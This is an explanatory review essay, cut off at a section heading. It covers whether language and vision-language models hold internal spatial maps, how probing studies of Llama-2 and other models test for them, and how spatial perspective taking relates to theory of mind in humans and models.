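# Spatial Maps in Foundation Models and Their Relation to Theory of Mind

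## What spatial maps and theory of mind are, and why they might be linked

Foundation models are large neural networks trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. They include language models, which take in text and produce text, and vision-language models (VLMs), which also take in images and answer in text. People ask both kinds spatial questions, such as whether Lyon is north of Marseille, which chair in a photograph is nearer the window, or what someone across a table can see. A correct answer may come from something like an internal layout or from an association in the training data, and the answer alone does not show which.

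One question is whether foundation models hold spatial maps. A spatial map here is an internal representation of where things are relative to one another that the model uses and that supports answers about relations it wasn't told. A second question is whether models that are better at spatial reasoning are also better at theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and perceptions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. A third is whether the two abilities share mechanisms. These questions can have different answers. A model could hold excellent maps but handle beliefs badly, and one model could outperform another on both kinds of test simply because it is larger and better at nearly everything.

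### Routes, layouts and points of view

The idea of a map in the head goes back to the American psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued in a 1948 article, *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, that rats learn more than chains of stimulus and response. Part of his evidence came from a 1946 maze experiment, which *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reconstructs. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a platform and follow a long, bending runway to food. The experimenters then blocked the runway and opened 18 new paths that fanned out from the platform. Of 53 rats, 19 (36%) chose a path that led almost straight to where the food had been, while nine chose the next most popular path. Tolman took this to mean that the rats had learned where the food was as well as how to reach it.

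Knowing a route to a place is different from knowing the layout around it. For example, a room four metres square might have a door in the middle of the south wall, a window in the middle of the north wall, a bed against the west wall, and a desk against the east wall, three metres from the south wall. Someone who knows a route to the desk knows a sequence: from the door, walk three metres, turn right, walk two. Someone who knows the layout can also walk straight to the desk from the bed or the window, even if they have never taken that path. Psychologists call this survey knowledge. *Navigating space and the developing mind* (Németh, Stojić and Nadasdy, 2025) describes an influential model in which people first learn landmarks, then routes, and then survey knowledge. It also describes the objection that some map-like knowledge is there from the start.

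The room also shows two ways of giving a position. An egocentric position is relative to an observer ("the desk is ahead of me, to the right"). An allocentric position is relative to the scene, whoever is looking ("the desk is by the east wall"). If the south-west corner is the origin, the desk sits at (4, 3) and stays there. For an observer at (x₀, y₀) who faces compass heading θ, with north as 0° and east as 90°, an object at (x, y) lies at

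```
forward = (x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ
right   = (x − x₀) cos θ − (y − y₀) sin θ
```

A person at the door, at (2, 0) and facing north, sees the desk three metres ahead and two to the right, while a person at the window, at (2, 4) and facing south, sees it one metre ahead and two to the left. The senses provide egocentric positions like these. Németh and colleagues explain that the brain typically converts them into allocentric positions to build a map, then converts them back when it uses the map to steer. Both conversions require the observer's position and heading, and the same formula gives another person's view if it uses that person's position and heading instead.

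Tolman's experiment no longer looks like strong evidence for a spatial map. Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 published studies with 47 experiments on similar mazes, and animals or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, they favoured paths next to the old route. The only light in Tolman's original room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have headed for the lamp. Few later experiments found animals doing that, but the human studies that did find shortcuts traced them to a visual cue. An animal can also find a direct way back to its starting point without a stored layout by keeping a running sum of its steps and turns, which is called path integration. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, also disputes the usual reading of Tolman's 1948 article as an early appeal to mental representations.

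Better evidence for maps in animals came from single neurons. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when the animal is at a particular spot, whichever direction it is moving. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* recounts that John O'Keefe, who discovered place cells, suggested that one could fairly easily work out a rat's location from such cells alone. Researchers who look for maps in foundation models have adopted this strategy, using the model's activations instead of neurons.

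### Where a map could sit in a model

Almost all current language models are transformers. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes how a transformer processes a prompt. The model divides the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a starting vector, and updates the vectors through a sequence of layers. These vectors are the model's activations. For a 200-token description of a room, a 40-layer model produces 8,000 of these vectors, each typically thousands of numbers long.

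Attention moves information between tokens. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. It compares a later token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds a weighted mix of their values to the later token's vector, with most weight on the best matches. If the text has already mentioned the east wall, the vector at "desk" can include that information, and the vector at the last token of a question can include information relevant to the question. The answer can depend on the described room only through these activations and their keys and values, so any map of that room must be in them. The location of Lyon, by contrast, is learned in training and stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes. It can appear in the activations once a prompt mentions the city.

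A vision-language model adds an image-processing stage before the language model. In the usual design, the system cuts the image into a grid of square patches. An image 336 pixels on a side, cut into 14-pixel patches, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the patches into vectors. A small connecting network then converts these to the format of the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes them alongside the words. The encoder also receives each patch's row and column, but these only give its position in the picture as seen from the camera, and two objects in adjacent patches may be metres apart in depth.

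### Four tests for a map

Evidence for a spatial map in a model can meet four requirements, each of which rules out something the others let through.

1. Decoding: a simple function of the activations recovers the positions of things. Usually the function is a linear probe, which researchers fit to activations to predict a property such as latitude.
2. Geometry: distances and directions among the recovered positions match the scene and not one observer's view of it. The desk should come out at (4, 3) whether the prompt describes the room from the door or from the window.
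3. Use: the model's answers depend on the representation. Researchers check this with causal interventions, in which they change chosen activations and see whether the answers change as a map would predict.
4. Inference: the model answers correctly about relations that nobody stated, such as the direction from the bed to the desk when the text located each only from the door.

Decoding is weak evidence of a spatial map on its own, because a network can carry information that plays no part in its answers. A VLM that only tracked patch positions would also pass a decoding test, though it would fail a test of geometry. Inference is also weak evidence on its own, for the same reason that Tolman's maze was. A model can get an unstated direction right by adding up the moves in a prompt, which is path integration and doesn't require holding a layout.

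Experiments by Qin and colleagues show that a model can pass some of these tests and not others. They gave 11 open-weight language models two statements about three entities, for instance that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, and asked what followed. Models above roughly ten billion parameters could identify Carol as Alice's granddaughter, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. By exchanging internal states between prompts, the researchers confirmed that the answers drew on a stored structure. These models therefore passed the tests of inference and use. However, they mostly stored separate pairwise links and joined them when a question required it, instead of placing all three people in one coordinate system. By the geometry test, this organisation looks more like a set of route segments, although Qin and colleagues call it analogous to a cognitive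 map. Their tasks involved kinship, age order and similar relations, not places, so a model might treat a room differently.

### Reading minds and taking viewpoints

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict what another person will do based on a belief that is no longer true. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues devised the best-known version in the 1980s to compare children with and without autism. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, a second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could pass by simply reporting where the marble is.

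Perspective taking is the part of theory of mind that deals with what others see, and psychologists divide it into two levels. If a card with the digit 6 lies on the table in the small room, the right way up for someone at the door, Level 1 is judging whether a person at the window can see the card. Level 2 is judging how it looks to that person, who sees a 9. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, point out that the division also applies to locations. Judging whether something is in front of or behind a person is Level 1, because it follows from their line of sight, while judging whether it is on their left or right is Level 2 when they face another way. Adults make Level 1 judgements quickly and without trying, but for Level 2 they have to make an effort and suppress their own view.

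Level 2 requires understanding that others see things differently and mentally transforming the scene, according to *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The transformation is often mental rotation, which means working out how an object or scene would look if it were turned. Level 2 is therefore where spatial skill and theory of mind most obviously overlap. Part of this link is true by definition. Seeing is a mental state, as *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* observes, so working out what someone sees already counts as theory of mind. The harder question is whether spatial skill is also related to attributing beliefs and desires, which may not require any mental rotation.

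### Grounds for a link in humans

Children acquire the two levels in a fixed order. *The Neural Oscillatory Basis of Perspective‐Taking in Autistic and Non‐Autistic Adolescents* puts Level 1 at around age two and Level 2 at around four to five, which is also about when most children begin to pass false-belief tasks. *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic demonstration with three-year-olds. The children were shown a partly hidden picture of a turtle and could say which parts of it an adult across the table could see. They did much worse when asked whether the turtle looked upright or upside down to the adult.

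The coincidence of ages is only suggestive, since language and self-control are also developing fast at four. The difficulty of Level 2 is also not entirely spatial. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment with coloured filters that involved no rotation. Three-year-olds chose correctly on 71% of trials when they only had to follow an adult's view, but on 44% when they had to compare that view with their own. Children of four and a half scored 79% and 74%, respectively. The younger children seem to have lacked a way to hold two conflicting views at once, and false-belief tasks require much the same ability.

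*Developmental changes in mental rotation ability and visual perspective-taking* reports more direct evidence on the link. Hamilton and colleagues tested children aged four to eight on theory of mind, Level 2 perspective taking and mental rotation, and found that theory of mind was related to Level 2 perspective taking but not to mental rotation. If that holds generally, the social and spatial tasks both depend on handling viewpoints, and mental rotation is a poor proxy for that ability.

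Some evidence for a link comes from brain imaging of the temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Reviewing earlier work, Prunty and colleagues note that Level 2 tasks activate the right junction but Level 1 tasks do not, and that the same region helps to distinguish self from other and to attribute mental states. However, *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* summarises a meta-analysis of false-belief and visual perspective-taking studies that found only small shared areas, around the back of the *left* junction and in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* cites one study that supports a common area for representing perspectives and a later one that provides evidence against it.

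Stimulation experiments could show whether the right temporoparietal junction contributes to perspective-taking, but their results so far disagree. Van Elk, Duizer and colleagues (2016), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the right temporoparietal junction*, had people imagine themselves in an avatar's position while a weak current ran through the region. One form of stimulation slowed them, but only in the first half of the experiment. *Intact embodiment during perspective-taking in older adults* found no effect of such stimulation in older people.

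The hippocampus provides a different kind of evidence, because some of its cells track where others are. In *Social place-cells in the bat hippocampus*, Omer, Maimon and colleagues (2018) trained bats to hang still, watch another bat fly to one of two landing balls, and then fly to the same ball. Of 378 neurons in the watching bats, 68 (18%) fired according to the other bat's position, and 39 of those were also ordinary place cells for the watcher's own position. To test whether the code was allocentric, the researchers compared flights when the watcher's head pointed more to the left with flights when it pointed more to the right, and the cells' maps stayed much the same. This rules out a code that turns with the head, but the cells could still encode positions relative to the watcher's fixed perch. *Multiplexed representation of others in the hippocampal CA1 subfield of female mice* raises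 this worry about experiments with a motionless observer.

Later studies let the observer move or control a moving avatar. *Hippocampal coding of identity, sex, hierarchy, and affiliation in a social group* (Ray, Yona and colleagues, 2025) recorded from bats that lived freely in groups of five to ten, and found neurons that encoded a bat's own position and heading together with the positions, headings and identities of several companions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 people as they used a joystick to chase prey across a screen. About 29% of the neurons tracked the participant's own avatar, and 26% tracked the prey that the participant went on to catch. The two codes were largely separate, but a simple linear transformation related them, and a decoder trained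 on one agent's position could also decode another's with above-chance accuracy.

A shared format for "where I am" and "where you are" would fit the idea that the brain built theory of mind on top of spatial maps, but tracking another's position is much simpler than representing their beliefs. The prey were coloured squares that followed a fixed escape rule, and some of the bat neurons that Omer and colleagues recorded also tracked inanimate objects. Németh and colleagues propose that social place cells may help children separate their own frame of reference from an allocentric one, and so solve false-belief tasks, but this is a conjecture. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar units in small artificial agents that cooperate in a maze, and disabling those units impaired coordination. Those agents are not foundation models, and their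 training explicitly rewarded predicting a partner's state, so it is less surprising that partner-tracking units appeared.

### Simulation or theory

How much theory of mind should rely on spatial skill depends on how mind-reading works, and there are two long-standing accounts of this. On the simulation account, people imagine themselves in another person's situation, apply their own perception and reasoning to it, and attribute the result to that person. On the theory-based account, people apply general knowledge about minds, such as the rule that someone who did not see a change does not know about it.

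*THETA-Rhythm Makes the World Go Round* (Gooding-Williams, Wang and Kessler, 2017) cites reports that supports a fairly literal simulation account of viewpoints, in which people rotate a representation of their own body into the other person's orientation. Adults' response times fit this account, since on Level 2 tasks they increase with the angle between the two viewpoints. Young children's errors fit it less well. When Ding and colleagues tested 163 four-year-olds, the children did best with a shared viewpoint, next best at 180° and worst at 90°. A rule such as "if she sits opposite, swap the sides" would produce that pattern, though the researchers caution that a strategy cannot be identified from scores alone. Imagining one's own body rotating may also be a different skill from imagining an object rotating. A defender of simulation could therefore reply to Hamilton and colleagues that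 their mental-rotation task might have measured the wrong kind of rotation.

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for two versions of the Sally story. In one, the text states that Sally was out of the house when Anne moved the marble. In the other, a picture shows Sally in the doorway of the small room, and whether she saw the move depends on what stood in her line of sight. If mind-reading works by rules, as the theory-based account holds, spatial skill should help only with the picture, where it is needed to work out whether Sally saw the move. If mind-reading always involves imagining oneself in another position, as the embodied form of simulation holds, spatial skill should matter for both versions, and damage to spatial representations should worsen answers to the text version too. A milder form of simulation need not predict that spatial skill matters for the text version,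 since one can pretend not to know where a marble is without imagining oneself anywhere in particular. If spatial skill made no difference to the text version, that would therefore count against the embodied form but not the milder one. If it did make a difference, the theory-based account would have trouble explaining why, unless general ability explained both spatial skill and performance on the story.

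## Reading positions out of a language model with probes

A linear probe is the standard tool for testing whether a model's activations contain positions. To predict a latitude, it multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts longitude the same way with a second set of weights. Researchers fit the weights on places with known coordinates, without changing the language model, and check the predictions on known places they left out of the fitting.

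In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used probes to look for a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of open-weight language models that Meta released in 2023. Two critiques from 2026 reuse their data.

### Fitting a map to Llama-2

The procedure has four steps.

1. Gurnee and Tegmark gathered names of places with known coordinates: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The world list came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and mixed cities with lakes, islands and buildings.
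2. They ran each name through the model and, at every layer, saved the activation vector of the name's last token. Attention in Llama-2 only reaches back to earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole name.
3. For each layer, they fitted a ridge regression from the saved vectors to latitude and longitude.
4. They used the fitted weights to predict the coordinates of held-out places and scored the predictions.

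Ridge regression chooses the weights by this formula:

```
Ŵ = argmin over W of ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²
  = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY
```

A has one row per place and one column per number in the activation vector (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter model). Y holds the true coordinates and W the weights. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second term penalizes large weights, because thousands of weights could otherwise fit coincidental features of particular names. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty, and Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by cross-validation within the training places.

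The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

```
R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²
```

Here yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. At a layer 60% of the way through each model, the probes scored as follows on held-out places:

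| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Larger models scored higher on all three lists. Scores also rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the world experiment on Llama-2-7B and found an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude at the input, before any attention. At layer 24 of 32, R² was 0.88 for both. The model's processing therefore adds a good deal to the location information in the last token of a name.

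Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting a question about latitude and longitude before the name made little difference to the scores, so the information seems to be present whether or not the prompt asks for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than they expected, and writing names in capitals had a somewhat smaller effect. They also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It raised R² by at most 0.02 on the world and US lists and lowered it on the New York list, so a weighted sum was enough to extract nearly everything the more flexible probe could find.

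### How a high score misleads

An R² of 0.9 sounds like a good map, but it need not be one. Suppose that four towns lie at latitudes of 0°, 2°, 50° and 52°, and that a probe can tell only whether a town belongs to the southern pair or the northern pair. Its best predictions are the averages of the pairs: 1°, 1°, 51° and 51°. Each prediction is off by 1°, so the squared errors add up to 4. The average latitude of the towns is 26°, and their squared distances from it add up to 26² + 24² + 24² + 26² = 2,504. The score is

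```
R² = 1 − 4 / 2,504 ≈ 0.998
```

This is nearly perfect, but the predictions don't show which town in either pair is further north. On the two southern towns alone, the same predictions would have an R² of exactly 0.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might have a separate feature for each country but no information about where the countries are. A probe could then learn from its training examples to output a latitude of about 46° for the France feature and about 36° for the Japan feature, in which case the map would be in the probe's weights rather than in the model.

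Barenholtz measured how well country labels alone predict a place's location. Assigning each place the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe achieved. Within countries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for its country, removing all differences within countries, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

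Withholding whole regions during training keeps the probe from learning their coordinates from examples. Gurnee and Tegmark did this one country, state or borough at a time. For each place, they measured the proximity error, the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Zero is best and random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, withholding a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, and withholding a US state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188. Withholding a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. The probes tended to put a withheld country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned the features, and acknowledge that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same pattern.

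When a single country is withheld, its neighbours remain in the training data, so a probe could use a feature such as "western Europe" to place France roughly between Spain and Germany. Barenholtz therefore withheld whole continents. Llama-2-7B's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. If the activations encoded a single pair of world coordinates, the probe should have generalized better. But the test is demanding. With the Americas withheld, the probe had to predict longitudes far outside the range it was fitted on, and a model could represent the layout of each region well without placing all the regions in a shared coordinate system.

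One of Barenholtz's results does favour regional layouts. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from the country label, then fitted new probes to what was left. Within countries, their predictions correlated with true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. The original probe had probably given most of its weight to telling countries apart, because differences between countries account for nearly all the variance. Llama-2-7B therefore has moderate information about where a place lies within its country, but this information barely affects the usual R².

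### Geography in words and spelling

A probe can recover some geography without a language model. Texts about neighbouring places tend to use the same words, so data on which words occur near each other also records roughly where places are. Static word embeddings capture this data by giving each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. A name of several words gets the average of their vectors. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to three sets of these vectors for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and got R² values between 0.50 and 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2.

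This signal comes from how close the vectors of place names are to those of certain other words. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names of places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places were closer to "dengue". Together, these words let a probe sort places by region, though none of them gives a coordinate.

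Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish places that share a name. Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which remove this ambiguity, and R² rose to 0.79 for both coordinates. On the same places, Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller language model, scored 0.77 and 0.81, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 and 0.90. The comparison slightly favors the static vectors, because the researcher supplies the identity of each place and the place list came from Wikipedia. Still, it shows that associations between words can produce most of the score.

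Maps with equal R² values can also differ in their typical error. The median error was 2,448 km for the static article vectors, but only 1,192 km for Pythia and 758 km for Llama-2-7B. R² uses squared errors, so a few very large errors affect it more than typical ones do. The median error may matter more for navigation or for judging which of two cities is further north.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used the spelling of the name as an even cruder baseline, training several kinds of predictor only on counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name. The best predictor reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York City. Spelling predicts location partly because many names contain the location. About a quarter of the places on the world list came with a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas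 County" so that the probed token would not be the state, but the state's name was still in the text.

Garg calls a baseline like this the floor, and the best score that the full input could support the ceiling. The space between them is the headroom, and a probe's result can be restated as the share of the headroom it covers:

```
share = (R² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

With the ceiling set to 1, Llama-2-70B's result for the world is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.77. Its result for New York City is (0.36 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.04, which is within the uncertainty of the floor. Llama-2-7B scored below the floor for New York. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the largest model's better result on New York as a sign that big enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg's result removes most of the support for that, because a larger model might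 instead make better use of borough names and street numbers.

At the scale of the world, probes find more geographic information in Llama-2's activations than in either baseline, spelling or averaged word vectors. The model builds up this information over many layers. The nature of the extra information is less certain. Much of it is better sorting of places into countries, which richer word associations could also provide. The rest is a modest amount of information about the relative positions of places within countries.

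### Newer models

Llama-2 and Pythia are old and weak by current standards, and both Barenholtz and Garg worked on these models or on published scores for them. Most studies of newer systems address different questions.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) does not use a fitted probe. It uses commercial embedding models, which return one vector for a piece of text. To build a north–south axis, one would take pairs of places from the far north and far south, subtract the southern vector from the northern one in each pair, and add up the differences. Every other place then gets a score for how closely its vector aligns with the axis. The paper reports that these scores recover meaningful spatial order. The method uses geographic information only to choose the pairs, so there is little room for it to create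 the map itself. However, it produces only a ranking, and the result needs the same comparison with static word vectors, which also contain geographic information.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested three recent open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They asked the models to describe the places at given coordinates in Los Angeles or London, and scored the descriptions by their similarity to text from Airbnb listings. Without further training, gpt-oss and Qwen scored lower than a description drawn at random from the training set, and Gemma scored slightly higher. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models had little geographic knowledge of these cities, which fits the weak New York results for Llama-2. But the comparison may underrate the models, because a random Airbnb description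 matches the style of the reference text even when it describes the wrong location.

Chu and colleagues then trained the models on descriptions from some districts and tested them in those districts and in others withheld from training. Coordinates written as text worked best for places in the training data, but a continuous code, which gives nearby places similar inputs, worked better in the withheld districts. A model can use text coordinates as labels for individual memorised descriptions, whereas the continuous code makes it more likely to infer what it hasn't seen from nearby places. Probing the trained models gave results consistent with spatial organisation, but the training was designed to produce it, so these results don't show that the models had it on release.

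### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe with many weights can learn a task even when the activations contain nothing relevant. Garg lists this as a known weakness of probing, citing 2019 work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. With 4,096 weights per coordinate and no penalty on their size, a linear probe can generally match the coordinates of 400 places exactly, whether those coordinates are real or invented.

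Researchers use control labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assign each place a random position, keep the assignment fixed, and fit the same kind of probe to it. The random positions are unrelated to anything the model learned, so the probe can only succeed on them by memorising. A probe that does well on real positions and badly on random ones is better evidence that the model represents position than a probe that does well on both.

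The control with random positions only works if the same places occur in both the fitting data and the test data, for instance in different sentences. If each place occurs only once, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, no probe can predict the random position of a new place, so the probe will score poorly on the control whether or not it has memorised the fitting data. Testing on held-out places already rules out simple memorising in that case, but the probe could still memorise where each country is. Withholding regions is therefore a more useful check for geography.

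Another remedy is to give the probe fewer inputs. Barenholtz compressed Llama-2-7B's activations to 300 numbers, the same size as the static word vectors, and R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and to 0.87 for longitude. The model's lead over word vectors therefore doesn't come from the probe having more weights.

Using only linear probes may miss information that a model encodes in a non-linear form. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained models on descriptions of how nearby places relate to one another. Non-linear probes then recovered positions more accurately than linear ones, unlike in Llama-2. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that the positions are absent, though a high score from a non-linear probe may partly reflect computation done by the probe itself.

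None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this and add some experiments on individual neurons. Causal follow-up studies go further by changing the activations and checking whether the model's answers change.

### Layouts that exist only in the prompt

The places discussed so far are ones a model could have learned about in training. For a layout that exists only in the prompt, such as the small room with the desk, the baseline is different. A probe has to recover positions more accurately than a simple summary of the prompt would allow.

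Othello-GPT is a small transformer that researchers trained on sequences of moves in Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. Working out the board from the moves therefore requires keeping track of the flips. Garg built a baseline that ignores flips and labels each square by who placed the disc there. It labelled squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe on the model's activations reached only 74%. When the labels were instead "belongs to the player whose turn it is", "belongs to the opponent" and "empty", the probe reached 99%, against 81% for the baseline. The model does keep track of flips, but it represents who owns each disc relative to the player about to move.

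A probe can thus fail because it is trained to predict positions in the wrong frame. In the room example, a probe for allocentric coordinates might score badly on a model that stores every position relative to the person at the door. Trying both frames would distinguish such a model from one that stores no layout.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, probed layouts described in ordinary text. They wrote three kinds of task separately in English, Chinese and Arabic:

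- Relations: the prompt gives facts such as "B is left of A" and "C is behind B", and asks where one object is relative to another that no single fact connects it to.
- Perspective change: the prompt gives a starting direction and two to ten turns, and asks which way the person is now facing.
- Step-by-step movement: the prompt starts at (0, 0, 0), lists moves, rotations, reflections and changes of scale, and asks for the final position.

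Each task had 2,000 training examples and 200 test questions per language. The models had to choose among four options with a single token, with no room to write out their reasoning, so guessing would score 25%. The probes predicted the relative position, the direction or the final coordinates. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with R² taken from the best layer:

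| Task | Accuracy: English / Chinese / Arabic | R²: English / Chinese / Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 49.0% / 47.5% / 31.0% | 0.37 / 0.24 / 0.26 |
| Perspective change | 28.0% / 28.0% / 26.0% | about 0 in all three |
| Step-by-step movement | 62.0% / 52.5% / 57.5% | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.42 |

In English, the scores peaked in the middle layers and dropped sharply before the end. An and colleagues take this to mean that the model builds a partial layout and then fails to carry it through to the answer. The drop would also be expected if the last layers were selecting the letter of the answer, which no longer requires the coordinates.

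The relation scores need a text baseline, which An and colleagues don't report. One of their sample questions shows why. Given that D is behind C, B is left of A, C is behind B, and E is right of D, the question is where E is relative to A. Counting the relation words gives two "behind", one "left" and one "right". Left and right cancel, which leaves the correct answer, "behind". The tally works because the path from A to E uses every fact exactly once. It would go wrong in questions with facts off the path, but it would still correlate with the true position, and a linear probe could pick up that correlation from activations that only record which words have occurred. An R² of 0.37 could therefore reflect a spatial layout, a word tally or both.

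The results for perspective change are easier to interpret. The probes found no trace of the direction the person was facing, and accuracy was barely above guessing, with errors biased towards common directions such as north and east. Without the heading, a model cannot compute a person's view from an allocentric layout. However, these are small models from 2024, and the test did not allow intermediate steps. A model that writes down the heading after each turn has a much easier task, so the result has little bearing on how such a model performs.

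Similar probe scores can also accompany quite different accuracy in answering questions. On relations, the probes did about equally well in Chinese and Arabic, but Qwen answered 47.5% of the Chinese questions correctly and only 31% of the Arabic ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had probe scores in English much like Qwen's, at 0.38 for relations and 0.39 for movement, but it answered only 0–4% of questions correctly across all tasks and languages. That is far below guessing, which suggests a problem with how the model formatted its answers or how the test scored them. An and colleagues give no explanation, so the Llama accuracies are poor evidence about spatial ability.

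### The same grid in six formats

If a model has a map of a described scene, the map should stay the same when the same scene is described in a different format. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested this with a game in which a model had to move an agent to a goal on a five-by-five grid within ten steps, choosing up, down, left or right at each step. The prompt gave the positions in one of six formats. Two used coordinates (JSON and chess notation), two drew the grid with symbols or words, and two described it in prose.

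Martorell ran 100 games for each format with each of six Llama-3 models. The two smallest, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, reached the goal about 10% of the time in most formats, which is no better than random moves. The two largest, with 70 and 90 billion, succeeded at least 74% of the time in every format, and the 90-billion model reached 98% with JSON. Format mattered most for medium-sized models. Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of games with JSON, but in at most 30% with any format that didn't use coordinates. All six formats give the same information, so a model that turned each into the same internal grid should not have shown such a gap.

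Results from probes on Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with this. For each layer and format, Martorell fitted a linear regression to predict which cell held the agent and which held the goal. Every regression fitted its training data perfectly (R² = 1.0), as expected with at most 500 examples per format and 4,096 numbers in each activation vector. As a control, Martorell shuffled the grid positions so that they no longer matched the activations. Regressions fitted to the shuffled positions scored far below zero on new data, and those fitted to the true positions did better at every layer. The activations therefore contain the grid positions, but the JSON prompts state the coordinates outright, so a summary of the text would contain them too.

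The more informative test fitted a regression on one format and applied it to another. Accuracy dropped sharply, though less between the two coordinate formats or between the two prose formats. Most of what the probes found was therefore specific to the wording, so the result mostly fails the test of geometry.

Some individual units responded to position regardless of format. Martorell found 448 units that correlated with the agent's left–right position in all six formats, 258 that correlated with its up–down position, and 373 that correlated with being on the border of the grid. These counts were well above those in a shuffled control. No unit was consistently linked to one particular square of the grid, so the model seems to have nothing like a rat's place cells. Any format-independent map it has is closer to a pair of axes.

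The activity of another 286 units, mostly in the middle layers, predicted in every format whether the model's next move would bring the agent closer to the goal. These units were also more active when the model read everyday spatial questions than when it read questions on other subjects, which makes them the experiment's best candidates for a general spatial mechanism. But when Martorell silenced all 286 and had the model play with JSON, it reached the goal in 55% of games, compared with 59% for the intact model. Silencing the units linked to position gave a rate of 62%. With 50 to 100 games per condition, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Either the model doesn't use these units to navigate, or it has the same information in enough other places to navigate without them.

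## Changing a language model's activations to see whether it uses a map

Causal interventions, such as Martorell's silencing of position units in a grid game, test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in it. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studied grammar and found that models used some of this information but not all of it. Editing the models' stored measure of verb bias, a verb's tendency to occur in one sentence structure more than another, shifted which structures the models preferred. The same activations also contained error signals that could have driven learning within a prompt, but the models did not use these signals when they produced text.

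### Copying, adding and removing

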